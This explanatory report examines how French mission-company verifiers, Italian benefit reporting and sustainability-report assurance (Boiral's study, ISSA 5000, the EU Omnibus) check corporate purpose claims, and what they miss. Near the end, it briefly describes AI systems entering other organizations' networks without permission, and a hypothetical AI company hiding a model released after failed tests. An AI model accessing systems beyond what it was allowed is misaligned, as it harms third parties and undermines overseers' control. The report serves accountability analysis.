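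Having a committee write the report removes one weakness of the Delaware statement, in which the board assesses itself. In KPMG's sample, 96% of the companies had at least one outsider on the committee, and 68% had a majority of outsiders, but the company still chooses the members. *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain) found that committees question management's decisions more than they represent particular groups. A worker with a grievance therefore can't count on the committee to raise it in the report.

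Readers may also struggle to tell whether a report gives the committee's views or the company's. KPMG found that companies often merged the committee's report with their own "mission report" or confused the two. The consultancy Utopies (2023) reviewed about 30 reports, of which 55% were titled "mission report" and 45% "mission committee report". The reports averaged 37 pages, and about 40% of their content covered progress toward the objectives. Many of the targets covered only a single year.

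### What the verifier does

The verifier, an independent third-party body, must be accredited and include proof of this in its opinion. Cofrac, the French body that assesses inspectors, laboratories and certifiers, grants the accreditation. No public body accredits the groups now assessing OpenAI.

Accounting firms and inspection companies both verify mission companies, but they follow different guidance. The inspection company Socotec (2025) works under ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard for organizations that verify claims. When KPMG (2025) verified Grenoble's business school, it followed guidance from the national body of statutory auditors. The opinion states that KPMG is not allowed to help prepare the information it checks, because that could compromise its independence.

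*Décret n° 2020-1 du 2 janvier 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) sets the timetable for verification. The first check must take place within 18 months of the mission-company status appearing in the commercial register, or 24 months for a company with fewer than 50 employees. Later checks follow at least every two years, though these smaller companies may ask for a three-year interval. A company may keep the same verifier for at most twelve financial years, according to French Business Law, a website with English translations of the French codes.

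The verifier reads the committee's reports and any other useful documents, questions the committee and management, and tests some of the figures in detail. *Article A210-1* of French Business Law also provides for site visits where necessary. Verifiers generally give limited assurance, the lower of the two levels.

Under *Article A210-2* of French Business Law, the verifier must give one of three conclusions for each objective in the company's articles of association: the company is meeting it, the company is not meeting it, or the verifier cannot reach a conclusion. If the company is not meeting an objective, the verifier must explain why.

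This goes further than ordinary assurance because a French verifier must also judge the company's conduct, so a company cannot pass just by reporting its failures accurately.

The opinion must accompany the committee's report. The company must also keep the opinion on its website for at least five years, according to the Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Portrait des sociétés à mission* (2021).

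### How a company can lose the label

Under French Business Law's *Article L210-11*, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court if the verifier finds that the company is not respecting an objective, or if the company fails to meet a condition of the status. The court's president can then order the company to remove the words "société à mission" from all its documents and websites, with a financial penalty if it does not comply. *Business-to-Mission Status*, a page on the government information site Service-Public, gives a competitor and an employee as examples of interested people.

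This right is much broader than the one Delaware gives to large stockholders. A French employee who owns no shares could ask the court to order the label removed. But that is the only penalty the article provides, and the company owes no fine for the failure itself. No court appears to have ordered a company to remove the label yet.

### Two missed targets at a renewable energy company

CVE, a renewable energy producer based in Marseille, has three objectives in its articles: to produce local renewable energy while limiting its own effect on the environment, to put people at the center of the company so that they can thrive, and to develop energy projects with local communities and share the value created. Cabinet de Saint Front, a Toulouse firm, verified CVE's record for 2025 and issued its opinion, *Avis de l’Organisme Tiers Indépendant* (2026), on April 28, 2026. The firm had also verified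 the company's 2023 results.

Saint Front based its conclusions on a decision tree. For each objective, it asked in order whether the company had set verifiable targets that the mission committee considered relevant, whether it had committed adequate resources, and whether it had reached all its targets.

| Objective | Verifiable targets? | Adequate resources? | All targets reached? | Conclusion |
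|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Respected |
| 2. People | Yes | Yes | No (with circumstances) | Respected |
| 3. Communities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Respected |

Under the second objective, CVE missed two operational objectives, on engaging its teams for the long term and on helping its people thrive. Saint Front, the verifier, attributed this to a change in the market that had led the company to reorganize, an outside circumstance that justified the shortfall under the decision tree. CVE also missed its target on a gender equality index, but Saint Front noted significant progress since the previous year. It concluded that CVE had respected the second objective and, overall, the objectives it had set itself.

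There is a good case for this leniency, because a company that sincerely pursues its mission can still miss a target when market conditions worsen. If companies lost the label whenever they missed a target, they would set easy ones. The decision tree therefore rewards a company that sets a demanding target and commits money to it.

It is hard to decide what counts as an outside circumstance. CVE did not control the energy market, but its managers chose how to reorganize, and their choices probably affected how employees felt about the company. Almost any company that cuts costs can blame its market. If bad trading conditions excuse a failure to look after employees, the objective is weakest when employees most need its protection.

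The opinion is also more specific about successes than failures. Saint Front reports that 93% of employees received training and that CVE gave more than €100,000 to its foundation. The opinion does not give the scores for the missed targets, how far CVE fell short of them, or how many people the reorganization affected. It refers readers to CVE's mission report for more information.

Even so, the opinion contains criticism that would be unusual in an American benefit report. Saint Front warns that CVE's environmental targets for 2030 have no interim milestones, so nobody can reliably judge whether the company is on track to meet them. A "yes" for the first objective therefore means CVE met its targets for the year, but those targets may not have been demanding enough.

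Suppose the invented AI company whose ninth model failed its tests were a French mission company, with an objective to release AI safely and a target of never releasing a model that fails. The verifier would have to record the missed target, and the public would learn about it if the company published the opinion. The company might argue that a competitor's launch had forced it to release the model, and a generous verifier could accept that as a circumstance explaining the miss.

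### How verifiers have treated other companies

For 2025, Citeo, which organizes the recycling of household packaging in France, received an opinion similar to CVE's (Citeo, 2026). It missed some targets under its fifth objective, "with circumstances", but the verifier still concluded that it had respected the objective.

A verifier still has some discretion after accepting that circumstances contributed to missed targets. Saint Front also verified Châteauform, which runs venues for business events, for 2024 and 2025. It found that the company had missed targets under its third objective, on events that respect people, places and the living world, and again accepted that circumstances played a part. This time it said it could not reach a conclusion.

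In another case, the firm Axis Experts Conseils had promised to "generate through our commitments a positive impact on society and the environment". The verifier said it could not gather enough suitable evidence to reach a conclusion on that objective, but found that the firm had respected a more specific one, on taking part in economic, social and environmental transitions (opinion on the website of PKF Arsilon, 2024).

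The objective is almost identical to xAI's charter purpose and to the general public benefit in the US model law. The case therefore supports Murray's argument that companies need a few measurable items, and it suggests the difficulty an auditor would face with many American benefit corporations. However, the firm may have kept records too poor for the verifier to reach a conclusion, so this one case does not show that such a purpose is impossible to verify.

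### Most opinions are missing

The number of mission companies has grown quickly. Utopies counted more than 1,000 in 2023. *Purpose-oriented oversight* (Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues, 2025) put the number above 2,000, and Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026) reported that it had passed 2,600 by November 2026. Most are small. In March 2022, the observatory of mission companies found that half were microbusinesses and only 2% were large groups.

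No official body collects the opinions, so nobody knows how many are negative. Two studies give partial answers, and they differ.

KPMG found that 98% of opinions were positive and that 68% included comments, usually on the company's indicators or its committee. If the figures refer to the 50 companies in its sample, only one opinion was not positive. KPMG thought the share of positive opinions might change. Its sample was favorable because it included only companies that had published a committee report by September 2022. KPMG also sells verification.

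The larger study, La Machine à sens' *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, covered 537 companies that had adopted the status between late 2019 and May 2022. Only 24% of them, about 129 companies, had posted an opinion on their websites. The rate was 13% among companies that had been mission companies since their founding. Of the companies with an available opinion, 78% had received a positive one. The others, nearly 30 companies, could have received a negative conclusion or a statement that the verifier could not conclude.

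These figures suggest that French verifiers reach unfavorable conclusions more often than KPMG's early sample implied. The true share may be higher still, because a company with an unfavorable opinion has more reason to keep it off its website. Publishing it would give a competitor or disgruntled employee the document needed to go to court.

Some of the opinions are missing for innocent reasons, since the newest companies may not have reached their deadline and others may have closed. KPMG's finding that 56% of committee reports did not include an opinion needs the same caution, because many of those companies had held the status for less than 18 months. But deadlines are unlikely to explain why three-quarters of the companies in the larger study had posted nothing.

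French companies still did better than the benefit corporations Murray examined in 2014, of which 8% had produced a report, even though an outside opinion costs more than a report a company writes itself. The law required publication in both cases, but nobody enforced it. La Machine à sens blames the missing opinions partly on a system "without safeguards", in which nobody makes sure that mission companies keep their commitments. It recommends that the state appoint an authority to monitor them and separate compliant companies from the rest.

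### Companies write the test and choose the examiner

A mission company chooses its own purpose, indicators, targets, committee and verifier, Carenews reports. Researchers from KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris describe this as a "marriage between freedom and rigor". French lawmakers wanted each company to define the impact it hoped to have, so they did not set a universal scorecard.

The verifier checks what exists and does not assess how ambitious the mission is, as La Machine à sens points out. A company with easy annual targets could therefore receive a better opinion than CVE, which set goals for 2030. In KPMG's study, half of the companies had set a target beyond the short term for at least one operational objective, and fewer than a third of those looked four or more years ahead.

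Lévêque, Levillain and Segrestin, in *Making Purpose Verifiable*, argue that verifiers and companies decide together what counts as verifiable. Drawing on focus groups and five years of interviews, they identify four approaches: turning the purpose into metrics, turning it into a procedure to follow, looking for a coherent story, and relying on discussion between the verifier and the company. These approaches overlap in practice. CVE's opinion, for example, combines targets, a decision tree and an explanation for the year's disappointments. The researchers warn that verification can reduce a purpose to box-ticking, but it can also help a company stay faithful to that purpose.

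OpenAI has yet to define progress toward its mission, so having to agree on a verifiable definition could be useful. But an outsider who helps settle that definition may find it harder to reach a harsh conclusion later.

The company also pays the verifier and can decide whether to hire it again, as CVE did with Saint Front. The independence rules for statutory auditors, accreditation and the twelve-year limit offer some protection, but the verifier still has a commercial interest in keeping a client for up to twelve years. A verifier known for negative opinions would probably attract fewer customers.

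Mission companies also influence the verification method. Their association, the Communauté des entreprises à mission, published the decision tree that Saint Front used in January 2024. Verifiers need some common method, and Saint Front notes that no generally accepted framework exists. But the tree covers when a missed target counts as respecting an objective, and the association's members benefit from a lenient answer.

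The association now wants the law to give companies time to make corrections when a verifier finds they have missed some objectives. B Lab's certification already allows such corrections. If the verifier published the original finding and then reported on the corrections, readers would learn more than they do now. If the company could make the corrections before the opinion appeared, the public might never hear about the missed objectives.

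The same association published a study with KPMG and Mines Paris in November 2026 to show the effects of the status. Of the responding companies, 38% said they had given something up for their mission, including 24% that had turned down a client and 15% that had chosen not to sell a product or service. These figures are self-reported, which weakens them as evidence that the mission can affect decisions. A verifier could ask for the details and include them in the opinion, which would make such claims much easier to believe.

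### Italy's external standard

Italy adopted a version closer to the US model law. A budget law that took effect in January 2016 created the *società benefit*, a company that names one or more "common benefit" purposes in its articles and appoints someone responsible for pursuing them. Each year the company must attach a report to its accounts and publish the report on its website, if it has one.

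The report describes the company's objectives, what it did to meet them, any circumstances that prevented or slowed its progress, and its plans for the next year. It must also assess the company's impact against an external standard that covers governance, workers, other affected groups and the environment. As under the model law, the company chooses the standard and assesses itself.

The external standard has an advantage over the French system because it covers subjects that a company may have left out of its articles. CVE's verifier looked at the subjects CVE had put in its articles, so a serious problem elsewhere could fall outside the opinion. An Italian company has to consider its treatment of workers even if its stated purpose is to protect forests. But nobody has to verify its answers, so it can describe that treatment more favorably than the facts justify.

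Italy also gives enforcement to a public authority, its competition regulator, which can use the rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices against a company that persistently neglects its common benefit without good reason. These rules allow fines, whereas a French court can only order a company to stop using the label and penalize it for refusing. The Italian regulator does not appear to have fined any company specifically for neglecting its common benefit. To do so, it would have to collect its own evidence, because the law provides no independent opinion.

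## Assured sustainability reports and the adverse events they omit

Large companies describe their effects on the environment, workers and communities in sustainability reports. Companies long published these reports mostly by choice, and many hired outsiders to give assurance on them although no law required it. Researchers have compared the reports with what journalists, campaigners and regulators recorded about the same companies in the same year. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for benefit reports.

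### Twenty-three reports and 116 events

Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, studied reports that should have been among the best. He used the list kept by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose guidelines most large companies followed, and selected every energy and mining company whose report for 2007 had one of the two top ratings, A or A+. This gave him 11 energy companies, including BP, Shell and Petrobras, and 12 mining companies, including BHP Billiton and Newmont.

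To earn an A, a company had to cover all 79 of GRI's core indicators and those for its industry, or explain any gap. The plus sign meant that it had also obtained external assurance. According to the list in Boiral's paper, 19 of the 23 reports had external assurance. GRI's principles also required balance, so a report was supposed to cover both the positive and negative sides of the company's performance.

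Boiral then used counter accounting, which checks a company's account of itself against sources the company does not control. Five researchers searched news databases, newspapers, government documents and the websites of campaign groups. They kept an event only if it took place in 2007, called the company's responsibility into question, fell under at least one GRI indicator, and was mentioned by at least two independent sources. This left 116 events, about five per company. The researchers looked for each one in the company's report, using keywords such as place names when the indicators did not help them find it.

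The companies described only 10% of the events clearly. They gave no information about 54%, and wrote about the remaining 36% so incompletely that a reader could hardly have recognized the problem. The 90% listed as "not reported" in the paper's abstract combines the last two groups.

| Company | What outsiders recorded | What the company wrote |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Penalties in Alaska | Gave the $12 million fine, the probation and $8 million in other payments |
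| RWE | A European Commission investigation into whether it had illegally shut rivals out of a German gas market | Stressed fair access to its networks and mentioned a Commission demand, but not the accusations |
| BHP Billiton | Disease, forced relocation and water pollution linked to a Colombian coal mine | Described its work on community relations and a complaint under international guidelines, but not the mine's effects |
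| Teck Cominco | Residents' plan to sue over more than 770 alleged environmental violations at an Alaskan mine | Argued that 99.9% of the mine's reported releases were carefully managed piles of rock |
| Newmont | Contaminated drinking water and clashes with local people at a Peruvian gold mine | Left out the problems and presented the mine as a leader on human rights |
| Shell | Alleged price-fixing of kerosene on the island of Réunion | Nothing |

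The reports averaged more than 100 pages, and Newmont's ran to 332, yet companies usually gave even the adverse events they disclosed only a few lines among long accounts of good works. Petrobras described about 30 awards. It also disclosed 86 spills, more than the year before, but the photograph it chose showed a spill exercise. Boiral found it implausible that companies had overlooked so many serious events, because the events closely matched the indicators.

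GRI's guidelines already had an indicator for each kind of event, so a fixed list of subjects was not enough to get companies to disclose bad news. Shell, which left out the most events, did not mention discrimination cases against it involving hundreds of Ethiopian and Malaysian employees, although one indicator covers incidents of discrimination.

Some of the events Boiral counted were accusations that a company might have disputed. He included them because GRI expects a company to respond to outside criticism even if it considers the criticism unfair. Shell may not have known how the kerosene case, or another case on misleading advertising, would end when it wrote its 2007 report, because the official documents Boiral cites for both date from 2008. The sample also covers only one year and two industries that attract unusual scrutiny.

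Boiral did not measure how assurance affects disclosure. Only four of the 23 reports lacked the plus sign that marks assurance, too few for a comparison, and companies that never hired an assurance practitioner may have left out even more. His result shows that assured reports can still have very large omissions.

Boiral's method could also find only events that someone outside the company had already reported. Omitting these events kept little secret, and Boiral suggests that admitting them would have made the reports more credible. Companies have a much stronger reason to omit failures that no journalist knows about, so the share of all adverse events left out of the companies' reports may have been higher than 90%.

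### Climate figures and investors' trust

*GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (2018) tested the assurance of climate reporting, a subject closer to what practitioners usually examine. It covered five years of reports from 21 energy companies, again selected from those with GRI's top ratings. Third parties had audited 93 of the reports, and 86 of those departed significantly from GRI's standards. The study concludes that assurance was ineffective in ensuring good-quality, representative data.

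This is harder to excuse than the omissions Boiral found, because a practitioner hired to check a company's emissions can fairly say that a lawsuit over a mine was outside the job, but cannot say the same of the emissions data. Still, the 86 reports did not necessarily contain false figures, since a company can break a reporting standard by leaving out a required breakdown even if every number it prints is right.

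Professional readers have doubts as well. Diouf and Boiral (2017), in *The quality of sustainability reports and impression management*, interviewed 33 people, including consultants, fund managers and analysts, about reports written under GRI's guidelines. The specialists in socially responsible investment, who use such reports in their work, were skeptical of them even after a decade of increasingly detailed standards. The interviews concerned the reports in general, so they do not show how much an assurance statement changes an investor's mind.

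### Why a practitioner can sign an incomplete report

Boiral did not examine what each practitioner had agreed to check, so his study can't explain why an assured report omitted a particular event. The way assurance works suggests three causes, which can act together.

A company chooses which parts of its report to have assured, and it might choose only its carbon emissions and injury rate in a report of 100 pages. The practitioner's statement appears at the back, where a hurried reader could take it to cover everything. Companies also narrow the report itself. *Narrow sustainability reporting boundaries 'can amount to greenwashing'* (Hinks, 2020) describes research on the reports of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock exchange. In 72% of them, the company limited the activities it reported on or used illustrative examples to suggest wider compliance. If a company reports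 only on its European factories, a practitioner can confirm every figure without learning about an accident in Asia.

A practitioner usually starts from a claim in the report and looks for records that support it, which shows whether the claim is true. Finding an omission requires starting from the records and looking for each item in the report. Teck Cominco, for example, stated that 99.9% of its mine's releases were piles of rock. A practitioner could have checked the release data and found the percentage correct. The 770 alleged violations would have come up only if the practitioner had also asked for the legal department's list of claims and compared it with the report.

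Limited assurance relies heavily on questions to staff, and the managers who decided what to leave out may be the people answering.

The last cause is materiality, the judgment of whether information matters enough to readers to include. That judgment depends on which readers the company has in mind. A fine of $12 million makes no difference to the value of BP, but someone living in Alaska might think it the most important line in the report. Managers usually make this judgment first, when they choose the topics. If the practitioner accepts their list, the practitioner never tests the topics they left out.

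### What ISSA 5000 changes

Under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, an omission can count as a misstatement. But the standard is written to fit any subject, from carbon emissions to a company's internal controls, and contains little about how a company chooses the topics of a sustainability report. In November 2024, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also wrote ISAE 3000, issued ISSA 5000, a specialized standard for sustainability assurance.

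ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, although practitioners may apply it sooner. Unless they do, a calendar-year company's first report under the standard will cover 2027 and appear in 2028. Australia has used its own version for periods from January 2025. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom among the countries that had adopted it by September 2026. In the United States, the accountants' institute is aligning its own standards with ISSA 5000.

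The new standard, ISSA 5000, deals with omissions more directly. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says a misstatement may lie in information "that's been omitted". The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) says practitioners must also understand how the company decided what to report. The XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, notes that the standard separates this process from the practitioner's own judgment of what is material. A practitioner who learned that managers had dropped a topic in the year of a lawsuit would have good reason to question the choice. But a practitioner can understand the process without testing its results, and a company can follow a sensible-looking procedure and still leave out its worst event.

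The reporting rules also affect how much a practitioner can demand. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the standard, distinguishes between two kinds of reporting framework. Under "fair presentation criteria", a company may have to disclose more than the rules specifically require to give a fair picture. Under "compliance criteria", it only has to meet the requirements as written. Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law does not say that a board may have to go beyond the section's four listed items, so it appears to set compliance criteria. A practitioner who found a serious harm missing from a Delaware benefit report would have to argue from the duty to assess the interests of the people affected, since there would be no general duty of fair presentation to rely on.

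Companies can still buy assurance on only part of a report. The practitioner must identify that part, so a careful reader can see the limits. In some countries the law requires assurance only on climate disclosures, and a company there could get a clean conclusion on its emissions in a year when its managers covered up a factory death.

ISSA 5000 also requires limited assurance to be "meaningful", meaning likely to raise readers' confidence in the information by more than an inconsequential amount. That is a sensible minimum for the practitioner's work. But readers tend to trust the whole document because some figures were checked, and a clean assurance statement could make them less likely to look for what the company omitted.

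A PBC could ask for an assurance engagement under ISSA 5000 or ISAE 3000. ISSA 5000 covers sustainability information however the company presents it, whether or not a law requires the report, so it would cover a benefit report's account of working conditions or energy use. A claim about AI testing is harder to classify. If it doesn't count as sustainability information, ISAE 3000 could apply, since it remains in use for assurance on other subjects.

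### Accounting firms and other practitioners

Practitioners who are not accountants, such as engineering consultancies, can use ISSA 5000 if they meet requirements on ethics, independence and quality control "at least as demanding" as the accountants' own. It is difficult to judge whether other requirements are as demanding, and the XRB reported that the IAASB expected to sign an agreement with the International Accreditation Forum to address this.

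Accountants and engineers each have an advantage in finding omissions. Accountants are used to reconciling lists, which helps them notice that an injury log has 15 entries and the report 12. An engineer who knows mines might notice that a report on a gold mine has no section on water. Neither skill helps much if the contract covers only two figures, so the scope of the engagement probably matters more than the practitioner's profession. Boiral did not compare the two groups, and his ratings record that a company obtained assurance but not who provided it.

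### The European Union keeps limited assurance

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to publish sustainability reports and have them assured. The first companies reported in 2025, covering 2024. Lawmakers planned to start with limited assurance and move to reasonable assurance later if that proved feasible. They dropped the second step in *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of the Omnibus I package, to spare companies the extra cost.

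| | Before the 2026 changes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large companies, and most listed smaller ones | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million |
| Limited assurance | Compulsory, with an EU standard due by October 1, 2026 | Compulsory, with an EU standard due by July 1, 2027 |
| Reasonable assurance | EU standards due by October 1, 2028, if feasible | Dropped |
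| Audit firms | Firm-wide approval, as for audits of accounts | At least one approved partner responsible for sustainability work |

Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026) confirms that limited assurance remains mandatory. The Omnibus I directive took effect on March 18, 2026, and member states have until March 19, 2027, to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The European Commission is basing its assurance standard on ISSA 5000. Until the Commission's standard is issued, practitioners can use guidelines that the EU's committee of audit regulators issued in September 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*.

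The directive also widens and clarifies what a company may omit, which includes trade secrets, classified information, and information whose disclosure would seriously harm its commercial position. Lawmakers attached conditions to keep use of the commercial exception exceptional, and a company cannot justify using it on the grounds that foreign rivals have no such duty. These omissions are "subject to assurance", so a practitioner must consider whether the company was entitled to make them. The US model law lets a benefit corporation withhold "proprietary information" from its public report without anyone checking the claim.

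The Commission has also rewritten the reporting standards. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on them, describes the new version as simpler and more streamlined in *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*, and says it applies to financial years from January 2027. Law firm DLA Piper's *EU consultation on revised ESRS* (2026), written when the text was still a draft, highlights changes to materiality that let companies focus on information useful for decisions. Shorter reports may be easier to read, but a company now has more room to conclude that an awkward subject was not material. The practitioner's limited assurance engagement is the main check on that conclusion.

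### Evidence in favor of assurance

The EU's reasons for these changes are some of the better evidence that assurance increases disclosure. The directive's preamble calls for clearer instructions on materiality to reduce the risk that assurance providers "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information. Companies had also complained about the providers' work. Lawmakers regarded this as a burden, but it implies that providers were pushing companies to publish more than they wanted to. The information may have been trivial, and the directive does not describe any adverse event disclosed this way.

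Practitioners also correct errors that outsiders never see. Suppose a mining company's draft report gives 12 serious injuries, the practitioner finds 15 in the hospital and payroll records, and the company changes the figure before publication. Assurance has led the company to disclose three more injuries, but the published report doesn't mention the correction. Boiral compared published reports with the news, so he could not have detected it. Corrections do become visible when a company restates a figure from an earlier year, because readers can compare the two reports. More restatements among assured companies would therefore suggest that practitioners were finding mistakes.

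The example also shows that assurance works best when a company has promised a number, because a number can be checked for completeness. A practitioner could have tested Petrobras' 86 spills, an adverse finding, against the company's own logs, but could not have tested Newmont's portrayal of its Peruvian mine as a human rights leader in the same way.

### An engagement that could find an omitted failure

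An assurer could catch an omission like the invented AI company's silence about its ninth model only if the engagement's criteria covered failures from the start. The company could commit to listing every model it released after a failed test and every incident in which one of its systems entered another organization's network without permission, along with what it did in response.

Someone would have to set the threshold before the year began, so that managers could not raise it after something went wrong. The threshold could reflect what matters to the people affected as well as to investors. A break-in at a small charity might cost the AI company nothing, but it should still be on the list.

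The practitioner would then check whether events in the records appear in the report. Inside the company, the practitioner would ask for test files, the incident log, legal claims, letters from regulators and staff complaints, choose entries from each and look for them in the draft. The practitioner should give reasonable assurance on the list itself, because a few interviews are unlikely to uncover an entry that managers want to hide. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents ran a comparable check on their set of transcripts.

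An outside search is also worth the modest effort. Boiral's team took nearly two years to work through 2,700 pages and 1,258 photographs from 23 companies, but a practitioner with one client would be looking for perhaps five events, and could ask the company to explain each one missing from the draft. Boiral recommends that the reports themselves cover the year's main events and answer outside critics, which would take only a few pages.

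The company must also be unable to suppress the result. If the company refuses to add the ninth model, the practitioner can give a qualified conclusion, but a company that hired the practitioner voluntarily could end the engagement or decline to publish. The duty to publish the conclusion, whatever it is, would have to be in the charter or in an agreement with a regulator.

If OpenAI's agreement with California required assurance, a practitioner could start with the more than 80 incidents that California says OpenAI admitted to and check which ones the company disclosed in its report. This check would miss unrecorded incidents, so the practitioner would also need to test whether staff log incidents reliably.
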